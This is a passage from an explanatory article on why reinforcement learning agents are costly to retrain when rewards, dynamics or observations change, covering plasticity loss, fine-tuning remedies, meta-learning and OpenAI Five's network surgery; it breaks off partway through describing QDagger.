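# The cost of retraining reinforcement learning agents when goals or environments change, and how far meta-learning reduces it

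## What a trained agent is and what can change around it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Researchers have used it to play Go and Atari video games, steer stratospheric balloons and make legged robots walk over rough ground. An agent normally learns for one reward and one environment. When either changes, it often has to repeat much of its training, which can take hundreds of millions of actions. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is one attempt to reduce this retraining. Designers do more training at the start, across many related problems, so that each later change requires little. How much this saves depends on what changes and which resources one counts.

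### Agent, environment and reward

At each moment the environment is in some state s, such as the position and speed of a car. The agent's policy, π, picks an action a, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r. An action plus the observation and reward that follow it make up one *environment step*, the usual unit of training data. The agent often observes only part of the state, but much of the theory assumes for simplicity that it observes all of it, as Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*.

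The standard mathematical description of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a list of seven items:

M = ⟨S, A, P, P₀, R, γ, T⟩

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a), called the *dynamics*, is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. P₀ is the probability of starting in each state, and R(s, a) is the reward. The horizon T is the length of an episode, one run from start to finish. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

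The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In a racing game used as an example in Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is 1 at the finish line and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.99, finishing after 100 steps gives a return of about 0.37 and finishing after 200 steps about 0.13, so the agent earns a higher return by finishing sooner. Many algorithms also estimate a *value function*, V_π(s), which is the expected return from state s onwards under policy π. This estimate is valid only for the P and R under which the agent learned it.

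### Why training takes millions of steps

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the millions. Training begins with random weights. The agent takes some steps in its environment, the algorithm uses the results to adjust the weights slightly (a *gradient update*), and the cycle repeats.

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why training a deep reinforcement learning agent is slow. First, each adjustment to the network's weights has to be small, because large ones overwrite what the network learned earlier. Second, a generic network starts with very weak assumptions about the problem (weak inductive bias), so it could fit almost any pattern and needs a lot of data to settle on the right one.

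The numbers remain large in 2026. The main experiments in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) ran for 200 million frames per game, and five times over for each game. At 60 frames a second, one run is about 39 days of continuous play. (Atari figures need some care, since one action usually lasts for four frames, so that 200 million frames are 50 million environment steps.)

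In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked how much experience an agent needs to match a person who has played for 100 seconds. Twenty people played eight simple games, and the researchers trained agents on the same games with two common algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. The better of the two reached the average human score after 1 million steps on a Flappy Bird clone and after 81 million on a platform game called coinrun. On two of the eight games, neither reached that score. The researchers didn't tune the algorithms for individual games, which probably hurt the agents somewhat. The bigger handicap is that the networks started from random weights, while the people already knew what walls, coins and gravity are.

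### Three kinds of change

Suppose a trucking company has trained an agent to drive its trucks. Fuel then becomes more expensive, and the company now cares more about saving energy and less about arriving early. Only the reward, R, has changed, because the roads and the controls are the same.

Such a change is easier to describe if the designers keep the objectives apart, as in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026), where the objectives are safety, time and energy. The reward at each step is then a list of numbers, r_vec, with one entry per objective. A *preference vector*, w, holds the weight of each objective, and the single reward used for training is the weighted sum

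r = w · r_vec = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

for d objectives, with weights that are usually non-negative and add up to one. Some invented figures show what a new w does. Let a cautious policy earn returns of 0.9 for safety, 0.4 for time and 0.8 for energy, and a brisk policy 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Under the weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) the brisk policy wins by 0.74 to 0.68. Under (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) the cautious one wins by 0.76 to 0.62. Nobody had to drive a truck again to find this out, because the separate returns were already on record. But some other policy may beat both under the new weights, and finding it takes training. (The outcomes in which a gain on one objective always means a loss on another form the *Pareto front*.)

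Now suppose it rains. The firm's goal is the same, but braking takes longer, so the dynamics, P, have changed. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, lists other such changes, including a heavier payload, a weaker motor and different terrain. In commerce, the dynamics include customer demand and lead times, the delays between orders and their delivery. Rachman, Tingey and colleagues (2026), in *MIRACL*, train agents to run supply chains with three objectives: profit, low emissions and even service. They note that a policy typically fits one configuration of the chain and needs retraining when costs, lead times or transport links shift. A single disruption can change both the dynamics and the reward, as when a closed route changes P and also raises freight costs, which changes the profit entry in the reward.

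Finally, the firm fits its trucks with a radar or an additional brake. This changes the interface, meaning the observations the agent receives or the actions open to it. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so the old weights do not fit the new agent until someone alters the network. Most research on fast adaptation leaves this case out. Beck and colleagues note that in practice S and A are usually the same for all tasks, and Biedenkapp's formal framework defines them to be the same. In a milder version of this change, the format stays the same but the content changes. One of the games that Truong and colleagues generated plays exactly like the Atari game Frostbite but shows a jungle instead of the Arctic. This would hardly trouble a person, but a network trained on the original pixels has never received inputs like these.

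It also matters whether the agent has any information about the change. In a toy case from Biedenkapp, the action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An agent that receives the context as an input can always earn the reward. An agent that doesn't has to guess on its first attempt, but can then work out the context from that single reward. The haulage firm can pass its own preferences to the agent, but it does not know how slippery the road is this morning, so the agent has to infer that from experience.

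### Tasks, and ways of training for them

A *task* is one environment together with one reward function, or formally one MDP. Changing the preference vector, the road surface or the sensors gives a new task. A *task distribution*, p(M), is the collection from which designers draw tasks for training and testing, for example driving on every surface from dry asphalt to ice.

Beck and colleagues use the example of a robot cook that has to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, with its own layout and appliances and with pots hidden in cupboards. It is a convenient example for the remaining terms:

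- *Training from scratch* means starting a new network from random weights in that kitchen. This is slow, and because early behaviour is random it is also dangerous.
- *Fine-tuning* means taking a robot that already cooks elsewhere and continuing to train its weights in the new kitchen.
- *Pretraining* means training beforehand in many kitchens at once. The aim is to cook well in those kitchens, and nothing in the training explicitly rewards learning to adapt.
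- *Meta-training* also uses many kitchens, but it scores the robot on how well it cooks after a short time in each. What improves is the ability to get used to a kitchen. This phase happens once.
- *Adaptation* is whatever the robot then does in the new kitchen to improve, by updating its weights or by using its memory.
- A *held-out task* is a kitchen that the designers keep out of training and use only for testing. Without one, nobody can tell a robot that has learned to adapt from a robot that has memorised its training kitchens.

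The idea of meta-learning comes from psychology. Botvinick and colleagues trace the phrase "learning to learn" to an experiment by Harlow, who offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of them with food underneath. After six rounds he replaced both objects with new ones, and he repeated this with many pairs. Eventually the monkeys needed only one try with a new pair to know which object to pick, because they had learned the rule that all the pairs had in common. In meta-reinforcement learning, the counterpart of that rule is a learned procedure, f_θ, which takes the data the agent has gathered in a task and produces a policy for it. An inner loop runs this procedure within each task. An outer loop adjusts the parameters θ over many tasks so that the resulting policies earn high returns on average. According to Beck and colleagues, this approach has two drawbacks. Meta-training needs much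 more data than ordinary training because it trains an entire learning procedure, and the procedure may work less well on tasks unlike those it was trained on. Meta-learning therefore makes most sense where changes are frequent, so that one round of meta-training serves many of them.

### What counts as cost

Whether any of this saves something depends on the unit. Five are in common use.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
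|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | Actions taken during training | The computation behind each step |
| Gradient updates | Adjustments to the network's weights | The size of each update, and all data collection |
| Wall-clock time | Hours from start to finish | How many machines were running |
| Machine-hours | Machines multiplied by hours | How long anyone had to wait |
| Real data | Steps on a physical robot or in a live business | Everything done in simulation |

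The first three can rank the same algorithms in different orders. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. SAC stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. TD-MPC2 does this too, and also learns a model of the environment that it uses to plan. Both generally needed fewer environment steps than PPO, which learns from fresh data and then discards it. But PPO often reached a good policy in less real time, because it ran 2,048 copies of the environment in parallel while the other two ran one. These were the customary set-ups, so the comparison doesn't show which algorithm would be fastest if all three ran in parallel.

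Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FlashSAC*, ran a modified version of SAC in 1,024 parallel environments, and it also trained faster than PPO in wall-clock time. A humanoid robot could walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training in simulation, compared with about 3 hours for PPO, and climb stairs after about 4 hours, compared with nearly 20.

FlashSAC also shows that a count of gradient updates means little by itself. Its standard runs in parallel simulators make 2 updates per 1,024 steps, or about 98,000 updates over 50 million steps. When Kim and colleagues trained in a single environment, they made one update per step, so the same number of updates would take about 98,000 steps. The updates also differ in size, since each draws on 2,048 stored steps in the parallel version and 512 in the single-environment version.

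Agents trained for the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time to train. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares three agents that learn a model of the game they play. Training them for 100,000 actions (about two hours of play) on the Atari game Breakout took 17, 27 and 75 hours. Learning such a model tends to reduce the steps needed but increase the computation. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same trade-off at 10 million steps, where an agent that did not plan improved faster per hour than one that planned with a learned model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) tells researchers to report both steps and wall-clock time, and treats unreported computation as a common fault in published experiments.

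Which measure matters most depends largely on where the steps come from. Truong and colleagues' software trains the larger of the two networks they tested at roughly 350,000 steps per second on one computer with four graphics processors. At that rate, the 81 million steps for coinrun take about four minutes, or a quarter of a processor-hour. A physical robot that takes ten actions a second would need 94 days of uninterrupted movement to collect as many. Hoppmann and Scholz name robotics, trading and transportation as fields where interaction is expensive. Designers in these fields train agents in a simulator first and then adapt them to reality, so the most relevant measure is the number of real steps the adaptation takes.

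## Why trained agents adapt poorly after a change

Fine-tuning a trained model on a new task works well for image classifiers and language models, but the results vary far more for reinforcement learning agents. For these agents, it is sometimes fast, sometimes about as slow as training from scratch, and sometimes slower. Fine-tuning can be slow because the agent's value estimates are out of date, it collects the wrong data, its features fit the old environment too closely, or its network has become harder to train. Several of these problems often occur together, and researchers disagree about which matters most.

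### Out-of-date values

The Bellman equation shows why value estimates go out of date when the reward or the dynamics change. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, write it for episodes of fixed length. With the discount factor γ added, it is

Q_π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_π(s′)

Here Q_π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. The right side contains the reward R, the dynamics P and the value of the next state, which in turn depends on the states after it. A change to the reward or dynamics in one state therefore alters the value of every state from which the agent can reach it.

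Suppose a truck drives past three stops, A, B and C, to a depot. Reaching the depot earns a reward of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the truck always drives forward. The table gives the value of each stop before and after two changes.

| | Value at A | Value at B | Value at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Fuel now costs 0.6 per move | −0.82 | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| Ice makes half of all moves fail | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

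Both changes alter all three values. Expensive fuel also makes the old policy wrong, because a truck at A or B should stay where it is if waiting costs nothing. On ice, the truck should still drive on, so the agent could keep its behaviour even though its value estimates are wrong.

Correcting the estimates takes time because most algorithms use *bootstrapping*, which moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. After a change, this target combines new rewards with outdated estimates. When fuel becomes expensive, the first correction at A gives −0.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.21, so the agent still prefers driving. Even if the agent updates all three stops at once, A takes three rounds to correct because the change moves back only one stop per round. Real episodes can last hundreds of steps, and each update to a neural network makes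 only a small part of the correction. PPO learns a policy directly but has the same problem, because it uses value estimates to judge its actions.

### Too little exploration, and skills lost on the way

An untrained agent tries almost every action, but with training it comes to pick the one it rates highest nearly every time, so it rarely tries the alternatives when the best action changes. If a new task requires five unfamiliar actions in a row, with four actions to choose from each time, an agent that chooses at random will find the sequence about once in 1,000 attempts. A trained agent that gives each of those actions a probability of 1% will find it once in 10 billion. Designers can add randomness again, but the agent will behave worse in the meantime.

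An agent can also lose skills it still needs, because its own behaviour determines which states it visits and so which data it learns from. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that can pick up objects but must now learn to open a drawer and then move an object. Early in fine-tuning, all its data come from the closed drawer. The updates that teach it to open the drawer also change the weights it uses for picking things up, and nothing in the data corrects the damage. By the time the robot can open the drawer, it has forgotten how to pick things up. Classifiers have this problem less, because their designers can train them on examples from the whole new data set from the start.

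Wołczyk and colleagues tested this with a simulated arm that had to hammer in a nail, push an object, unplug a peg and push another object around a wall, in that order. Although the pre-trained agent could already do the last two tasks, plain fine-tuning performed almost the same as training from scratch.

Wołczyk and colleagues tested fine-tuning in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. They began with a network that had learned to imitate a rule-based program from 115 billion recorded steps. It scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Fine-tuning made the network worse, and it did not recover. The network was a slightly poor copy of a good player, not one missing a whole skill, so it seldom reached the later levels during fine-tuning and forgot how to play them. According to Wołczyk and colleagues, slight changes in the reward often produce the same situation,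 so even a modest change of goal can start this kind of forgetting.

### Features that fit the old environment

Agents can fail completely when only the look of the environment changes, even though the Bellman equation stays the same and the old policy is still right. Gamrian and Goldberg (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The agent scored 302 on the normal game. They also made four versions with the same rules and small visual additions. The agent scored 3 with a fixed rectangle in the background, 0 with a moving square, 2 with green lines, and 0 with diagonal lines.

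Gamrian and Goldberg found that fine-tuning an old agent took at least as long as training a new one. They trained on each version for 60 million frames and tried several fine-tuning methods, such as freezing some layers or resetting others to random weights. With the fixed rectangle, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while agents that started from the old weights struggled to pass 200.

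Their next experiment showed that the old policy was intact. They trained a separate image model to redraw each frame of the altered game as a frame of the original, using only frames that an untrained agent had collected in the two games. When the old agent received the redrawn frames, it scored between 300 and 362 with no further training. Adaptation still required 260,000 to 384,000 training iterations for the image model, but this was mostly computation rather than play.

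Mahajan, Pacchiano and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Undo*, developed this idea into a more general method. They changed the observations of simulated robots and simplified Atari games, for example by rotating the coordinates, adding ten times as many sensors, or replacing sensor readings with pixels. Their method has four steps:

1. Play the same random sequence of actions in the old and new environments.
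2. Record the observations at each moment, over several repetitions.
3. Train a network to translate the new observations so that their average and spread match those of the old ones at each moment.
4. Let the old policy act on the translated observations.

This method needs no rewards from the new environment. It beat both training from scratch and fine-tuning, and it often came close to the best possible score with about a tenth of the samples that training from scratch needed. Mahajan and colleagues also proved that it has an advantage over learning from scratch when the translation is linear and the old task's best values are a linear function of its features. But they assume that the two environments differ only in their observations, and that the agent can take as many steps as it needs in the old one. The first assumption might hold for a truck with new cameras, but it would fail on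 an icy road because ice changes how the truck moves.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a wider range of changes to Atari games, using HackAtari, a tool that alters a game by overwriting parts of its memory. Many of the changes make the game easier. One version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stops all the cars. One version of Pong keeps the opponent's paddle still while the ball flies towards the agent. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but earlier work had found that agents estimate the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows it.

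In the comparison, more than 120 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version. People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The agents, after 200 million frames of training, mostly did worse on the altered versions. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, though it still averaged above the level of expert humans across the wider set of altered games.

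Some of the agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most gameplay changes still did. Overfitting to the old graphics therefore explains only part of the problem. An agent can also rely on patterns in the game that the designers never meant it to use, such as the way the opponent moves.

The altered games remain winnable. In *HackAtari* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, agents trained directly on the altered games learned to play them.

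*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reports similar drops in 15 Atari games rebuilt to run on graphics processors. PPO agents scored lower after most of the alterations, including some that only changed how objects looked. Delfosse and colleagues caution that certain alterations change the best strategy, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent relied on a shortcut. In their software, 100 million steps of training from pixels take less than an hour on one processor, so training a new agent takes fairly little computing time.

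The 2025 and 2026 experiments measured how far the score fell at the moment of the change, without any fine-tuning. The agents might recover quickly with a little more training. The Breakout experiment tested recovery, but with an older algorithm and three runs per setting.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Sometimes the network itself is the obstacle. *Loss of plasticity* means that a trained network has become worse at learning new things, often worse than a new network with random weights. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measure the ability to learn as the share of the error that further training removes:

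gain = (L₀ − L_k) / L₀

L₀ is the error on the new task at the start, and L_k is the expected error after k gradient updates. A gain near 0 means the updates barely reduce the error. Dividing by L₀ makes networks with different starting errors comparable.

Dohare and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) found that networks trained on one task after another lost their ability to learn. In some of their tests, simulated robots faced a new, randomly chosen amount of friction in each task. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting the units that the network uses least.

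One of several proposed explanations for what goes wrong inside the network is that some units become *dormant*. A common type of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If its input is negative for every state, its gradient is also zero, and training can no longer revive it. Sokar and colleagues (2023), whom Wu and colleagues credit with identifying the phenomenon in reinforcement learning, found that more and more units become inactive during training, so they detected and recycled them.

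A second explanation is *rank collapse*. In a table of the network's features for many states, with one row per state, the rank is roughly the number of independent features. When the rank is low, the last layer receives nearly the same input for different states and cannot give them very different values. Wu and colleagues argue that a related matrix, which describes how the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, can also lose rank. This is very unlikely with random starting weights, but it may not be for an agent that continues training from old weights.

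However, a high rank does not guarantee that a network can learn. Wang and colleagues constructed a small network whose features had a rank of n − 2 on n inputs, almost the maximum, and a task on which it could make no progress at any learning rate. Its features were varied, but none pointed in the direction the task required. A sufficiently wide random network would, with high probability, remove nearly all the error in one update. These proofs concern regression and classification, and the constructions are deliberately artificial, but they suggest that a designer cannot judge from rank alone whether an agent is worth fine-tuning.

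Gradients can also shrink as an agent gathers experience. Many agents store their experience in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. After k episodes, the newest one makes up 1/k of the buffer. Wu and colleagues consider an agent that refits its value function after every episode. The previous fit already minimised the error on the older data, so at the start of the new fit only the new episode contributes a gradient, which is multiplied by 1/k. Their argument sets aside a second term, which comes from the changing targets. An agent that stores 1,000 episodes of an old task and then plays 10 of a new one will draw only about 1% of its samples from the new task.

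One remedy is *sample weight decay*, which makes the agent sample recent experience more often. Each stored step gets the weight max(w_min, 1 − age/T), where T sets how quickly the weight falls and w_min sets a minimum so that old data can still be sampled. On simulated robots and Atari games, this raised scores by 13.7% to 30.1%. On one humanoid running task, the gain was largest when the agent made five updates per environment step. The opposite weighting, which favoured old data, produced smaller gradients and lower scores. The tasks stayed the same in all these tests, so a benefit after a change of task is plausible but was not tested.

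The last explanation is the *primacy bias* that Nikishin and colleagues described in 2022, in which agents overfit to their earliest experience, gathered when their policy was still poor. Their remedy was to periodically give the network new random weights and let it relearn from the replay buffer. The agent loses little from a reset if the buffer still holds good data. But after the task changes, the buffer mostly holds data from the old task, and a reset discards the knowledge that fine-tuning was meant to reuse.

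PPO agents that control robots usually explore by adding random noise to each action, and Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of noise also significantly influences how much plasticity the agents lose. An agent may also lose plasticity before it acts, while it trains on a fixed set of recorded data. For this case, *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training a new, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy and then continuing with the new network.

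### Lost plasticity or instability?

Two studies from 2026 question whether lost plasticity is the main problem. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) studied environments that change gradually. In one, the body mass of a simulated robot drifted up and down, changing every ten episodes. In another, an agent moved through four rooms with a slippery floor that sometimes replaced its chosen action with another.

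Chua and colleagues compared two kinds of remedy. One restores plasticity, either by resetting the last layer halfway through training or by continually resetting the least used units. The other protects old knowledge, for example through synaptic consolidation, which keeps several copies of the weights that change at different speeds and pull each other's values closer. The protective methods did better in both environments, and best when combined with successor features, which separate predictions about the future from the reward. Ordinary networks still did worse when enlarged. They concluded that when changes are gradual, the main obstacle is instability, meaning that new learning disrupts old.

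This conclusion is limited because Chua and colleagues inferred the role of plasticity from which remedies worked, without measuring plasticity directly. The drift also made old knowledge more useful, since a robot whose mass goes up and down will meet roughly the same masses again. Less regular kinds of drift gave similar results, but the mass still had to stay in a range that the simulator could handle. A company that makes a single, permanent change to its goal gains much less from remembering the old one. Dohare and colleagues' friction tests, which used a separate setting for each task, are closer to that case.

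Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, use "instability" in another sense, to mean value estimates that grow without limit. Because bootstrapping feeds the network's own estimates back into its training targets, an estimate that is too high can raise others, which can then raise it further. They compared four versions of SAC, trained for a million steps on three simulated walking and running tasks with random noise in the observations or the actions: plain SAC, SAC with resets every 200,000 steps, SAC with layer normalisation (which rescales the signals inside each layer to keep them in a normal range), and SAC with both.

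Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew with the noise in the observations. Nearly all the runs that failed on the four-legged running task had also lost much of their plasticity. But in the hardest setting on this task, plain SAC's value estimates exploded, and the agent never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp concluded that stable value learning matters more in noisy environments than avoiding a bias towards early data. Layer normalisation mainly prevented the explosion, and some plasticity was still lost. Resets both prevented the explosion and preserved plasticity, but adding layer normalisation to them made results worse at every level of observation noise.

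Values exploded on the four-legged task but not on the humanoid walking task, so the evidence that this explosion dominates in hard settings comes from one task. On the easiest task, noise seemed to preserve plasticity. The two explanations also overlap. Earlier research found that training a network on very large targets severely damages its plasticity, so exploding values may be one cause of plasticity loss. None of these agents had to move to a new task after training. A direct test would fine-tune agents after a single lasting change and measure forgetting, value errors and plasticity in the same runs.

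### When fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning can work well if the agent keeps its old skills while it learns. Wołczyk and colleagues added standard methods for reducing forgetting to the tasks on which plain fine-tuning had failed. The most successful method on the robot arm was *behavioural cloning*. Before fine-tuning, they stored a set of old states with the old policy's actions. During fine-tuning, they penalised the new policy for departing from the old one in those states. With this method, the arm completed all four stages in 80% of attempts.

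In NetHack the best method was *kickstarting*, which applies the same kind of penalty in the states the agent is currently visiting. It raised the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000, a record for neural networks in that version of the game. Kickstarting failed on the robot arm because the old policy had not learned the first two stages, so the penalty held the agent to useless behaviour there. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many connected rooms, behavioural cloning learned faster and scored higher than plain fine-tuning or training from scratch. The benefit appeared at about 20 million steps, when the agent began to reach the rooms it had already learned.

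Good data also help because the agent doesn't have to find them by exploring. In *MHWA* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 5,000 steps of expert play was tested on five held-out Atari games. It was competitive with an earlier model on Pong and Yars' Revenge, somewhat behind on two others, and weaker on Robotank. On Gravitar it averaged 310.5 points, a little under halfway between random play (173) and DQN, a standard agent (473). *MHWA* calls the benefit "meaningful but not uniform".

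An agent's learned features are sometimes worth keeping even when its policy no longer works. Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis (2018), in *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari*, trained the feature layers of a new network to resemble those of an agent that already played a related game, and started the policy from random weights. An agent with features from Breakout learned Pong about 800,000 samples sooner, in a run of 40 million steps, but settled at a slightly lower score. Features from Pong shortened training on Breakout by thousands of games, with no loss in the final score.

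Whether to protect old behaviour depends on the change. A robot arm that must first open a drawer still needs to pick things up, so a penalty for departing from the old policy is useful. After the rise in fuel prices, the truck at stop B should no longer drive, but the same penalty would keep it driving.

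## What retraining costs in a large project

The researchers in the last section were able to train agents from scratch for comparison. In a project that trains one agent for months, the next change may come before a new agent trained from scratch can match the old one's performance. The best-documented example is OpenAI Five, an agent for the video game Dota 2 that OpenAI trained from June 2018 to April 2019.

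### OpenAI Five and its changing game

In Dota 2, two teams of five players control characters called heroes, and each team tries to destroy a building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained with PPO to play the game. The agent makes roughly 20,000 decisions in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes. In training, it played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

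The task kept changing during those ten months. The developers started with a simplified game and gradually added heroes, items and actions. They also changed the network, the observations and the training settings as they learned what worked. Valve, which makes Dota 2, released new versions with different rules, and the agent had to play the current version to face human professionals. The developers switched to version 7.21d only eight days before the match against OG. They changed something about every two weeks, while training a new agent to a high level took about two months.

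By the time of the match, training had used 770±50 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. The figure covers only the processors that calculated the weight updates, which accounted for roughly 30% of the dollar cost. The processors that chose the agent's actions accounted for another 30%, the machines that ran the games for 30%, and overheads for the remaining 10%.

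### Surgery on a trained network

OpenAI's developers avoided restarts with a set of techniques that they called *surgery*. Before resuming training, they converted the old weights into weights for a new network that would play in the same way. Formally, they required that

π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s

Here E is the code that turns the state of the game into the numbers the network receives, π is the old policy, and the hats mark the new versions.

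The simplest case is an extra observation. In October 2018 the developers added timers for the next appearance of certain creatures and power-ups. If the layer that receives the observations multiplies them by a matrix W, the wider layer uses

Ŵ = [W 0]

with a column of zeros for each new observation. A unit that computed 2x₁ + 3x₂ now computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 0·x₃, so the agent plays exactly as before. If the timer is useful, training moves the zero to some other value.

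Adding units inside the network is harder, because weights lead both into and out of them. Suppose that one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ and the next computes z = W₂y + B₂. To make y longer, the developers set

Ŵ₁ = [W₁ ; R], B̂₁ = [B₁ ; R′], Ŵ₂ = [W₂ 0]

where the semicolon means "stacked on top of", and R and R′ are random numbers. The old units give the same outputs as before. The new units give random outputs, but the next layer multiplies these by zero, so z does not change. The incoming weights have to be random because identical units would receive identical gradients and never come to differ. The outgoing weights have to be zero because noise would otherwise spread through the network. The agent would then play badly, and the large gradients that followed would destroy what it had learned.

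The enlarged network could not always match the old one exactly. Its core was an LSTM, a memory layer whose units feed into one another from one step to the next. Setting the new connections to zero would have kept the new units from affecting the old ones, but it would also have made the new units identical. When the developers doubled this layer to 4,096 units in August 2018, they instead gave the new connections small random weights, as large as possible without a noticeable loss of skill. The network grew from about 44 million weights to 157 million.

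New rules and actions needed a different approach, since no choice of weights can guarantee the same skill in a different game. The developers phased in such changes, slowly raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. They learned to do this from the "buyback" action, which lets a player pay to bring a dead hero back into the game. A script had controlled buyback, and when the network took over all at once, it used the action badly. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback, and its overall skill fell. With gradual phasing, the developers could go back and try a slower rate whenever skill dropped.

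Surgery could add parts to the network but rarely remove them, so obsolete inputs stayed as constants. One was a block of 128 learned numbers from an abandoned experiment. When a developer happened to set them all to zero, the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the unaltered one. Training had not produced this improvement, and Berner and colleagues could not explain why zeros worked better.

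### Rerun, the control experiment

Berner and colleagues performed over twenty successful surgeries, and many other attempts failed. To find out what the successful ones had saved, they then trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of the game and the final network architecture.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
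| Petaflop/s-days for weight updates | 770±50 at the OG match, 820±50 at the end | 150±5 |
| Processors calculating updates | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Surgeries | Over twenty | None |
| Games won against the other agent | Under 2% | Over 98% |

Rerun took two months, so twenty restarts at that rate would have taken 40 months, compared with the 10 months the project lasted. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, and add that without surgery they would probably have made fewer changes. The estimate also assumes that every restarted agent would have trained to the final level, although a weaker agent might have been enough to test some changes. On the other hand, Rerun used settings that the developers had found during the original run, and an early restart without them might have taken longer than two months. The 40-month figure is therefore only a rough illustration.

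Reuse saved calendar time, because the developers always had a strong agent on which to test the next change, but it ended in a weaker agent. Rerun needed about 20% of the computation used for OpenAI Five and won over 98% of its games against the final version. Rerun was still improving when the developers stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. Berner and colleagues see little need for surgery when the environment is ready and well understood from the start. Theirs was not, and they could not have trained Rerun first, because its design depended on ten months of trial and error.

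The comparison does not show why OpenAI Five did worse. Besides the surgeries, it went through many experimental changes to settings such as the learning rate, and each agent was trained only once. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest that updates of the usual size may have damaged the network over the long run, a form of plasticity loss, but their evidence comes from a different game.

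The longer training route sometimes helped. In tests with all items available from the start, an item called Divine Rapier caused a feedback loop that made the new agent worse. A hero who dies drops the Rapier, and either team can pick it up. After the developers banned the item, the agent's skill kept rising. OpenAI Five had never had this problem, perhaps because the Rapier became available only after the agent had learned to value its team's reward as much as its own.

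### Teaching a new agent from an old one

Surgery requires the new network to resemble the old one, so it cannot, for example, turn a network that outputs action probabilities into one that estimates values. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) proposed a method in which the old agent teaches a new agent of almost any design. They use "reincarnating" for any reuse of earlier computation between versions of an agent or between different agents. They estimated that repeating the training of AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, would cost about $3.2 million.

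Their method, *QDagger*, needs the old agent's policy, π_T, and some of its stored experience. The new agent, or student, learns action values, Q(s, a). Training has three stages:

1. The student trains on the teacher's stored experience, without playing.
2. The student plays and trains on its own experience, while the teacher's policy shows what the teacher would have done in the same states.
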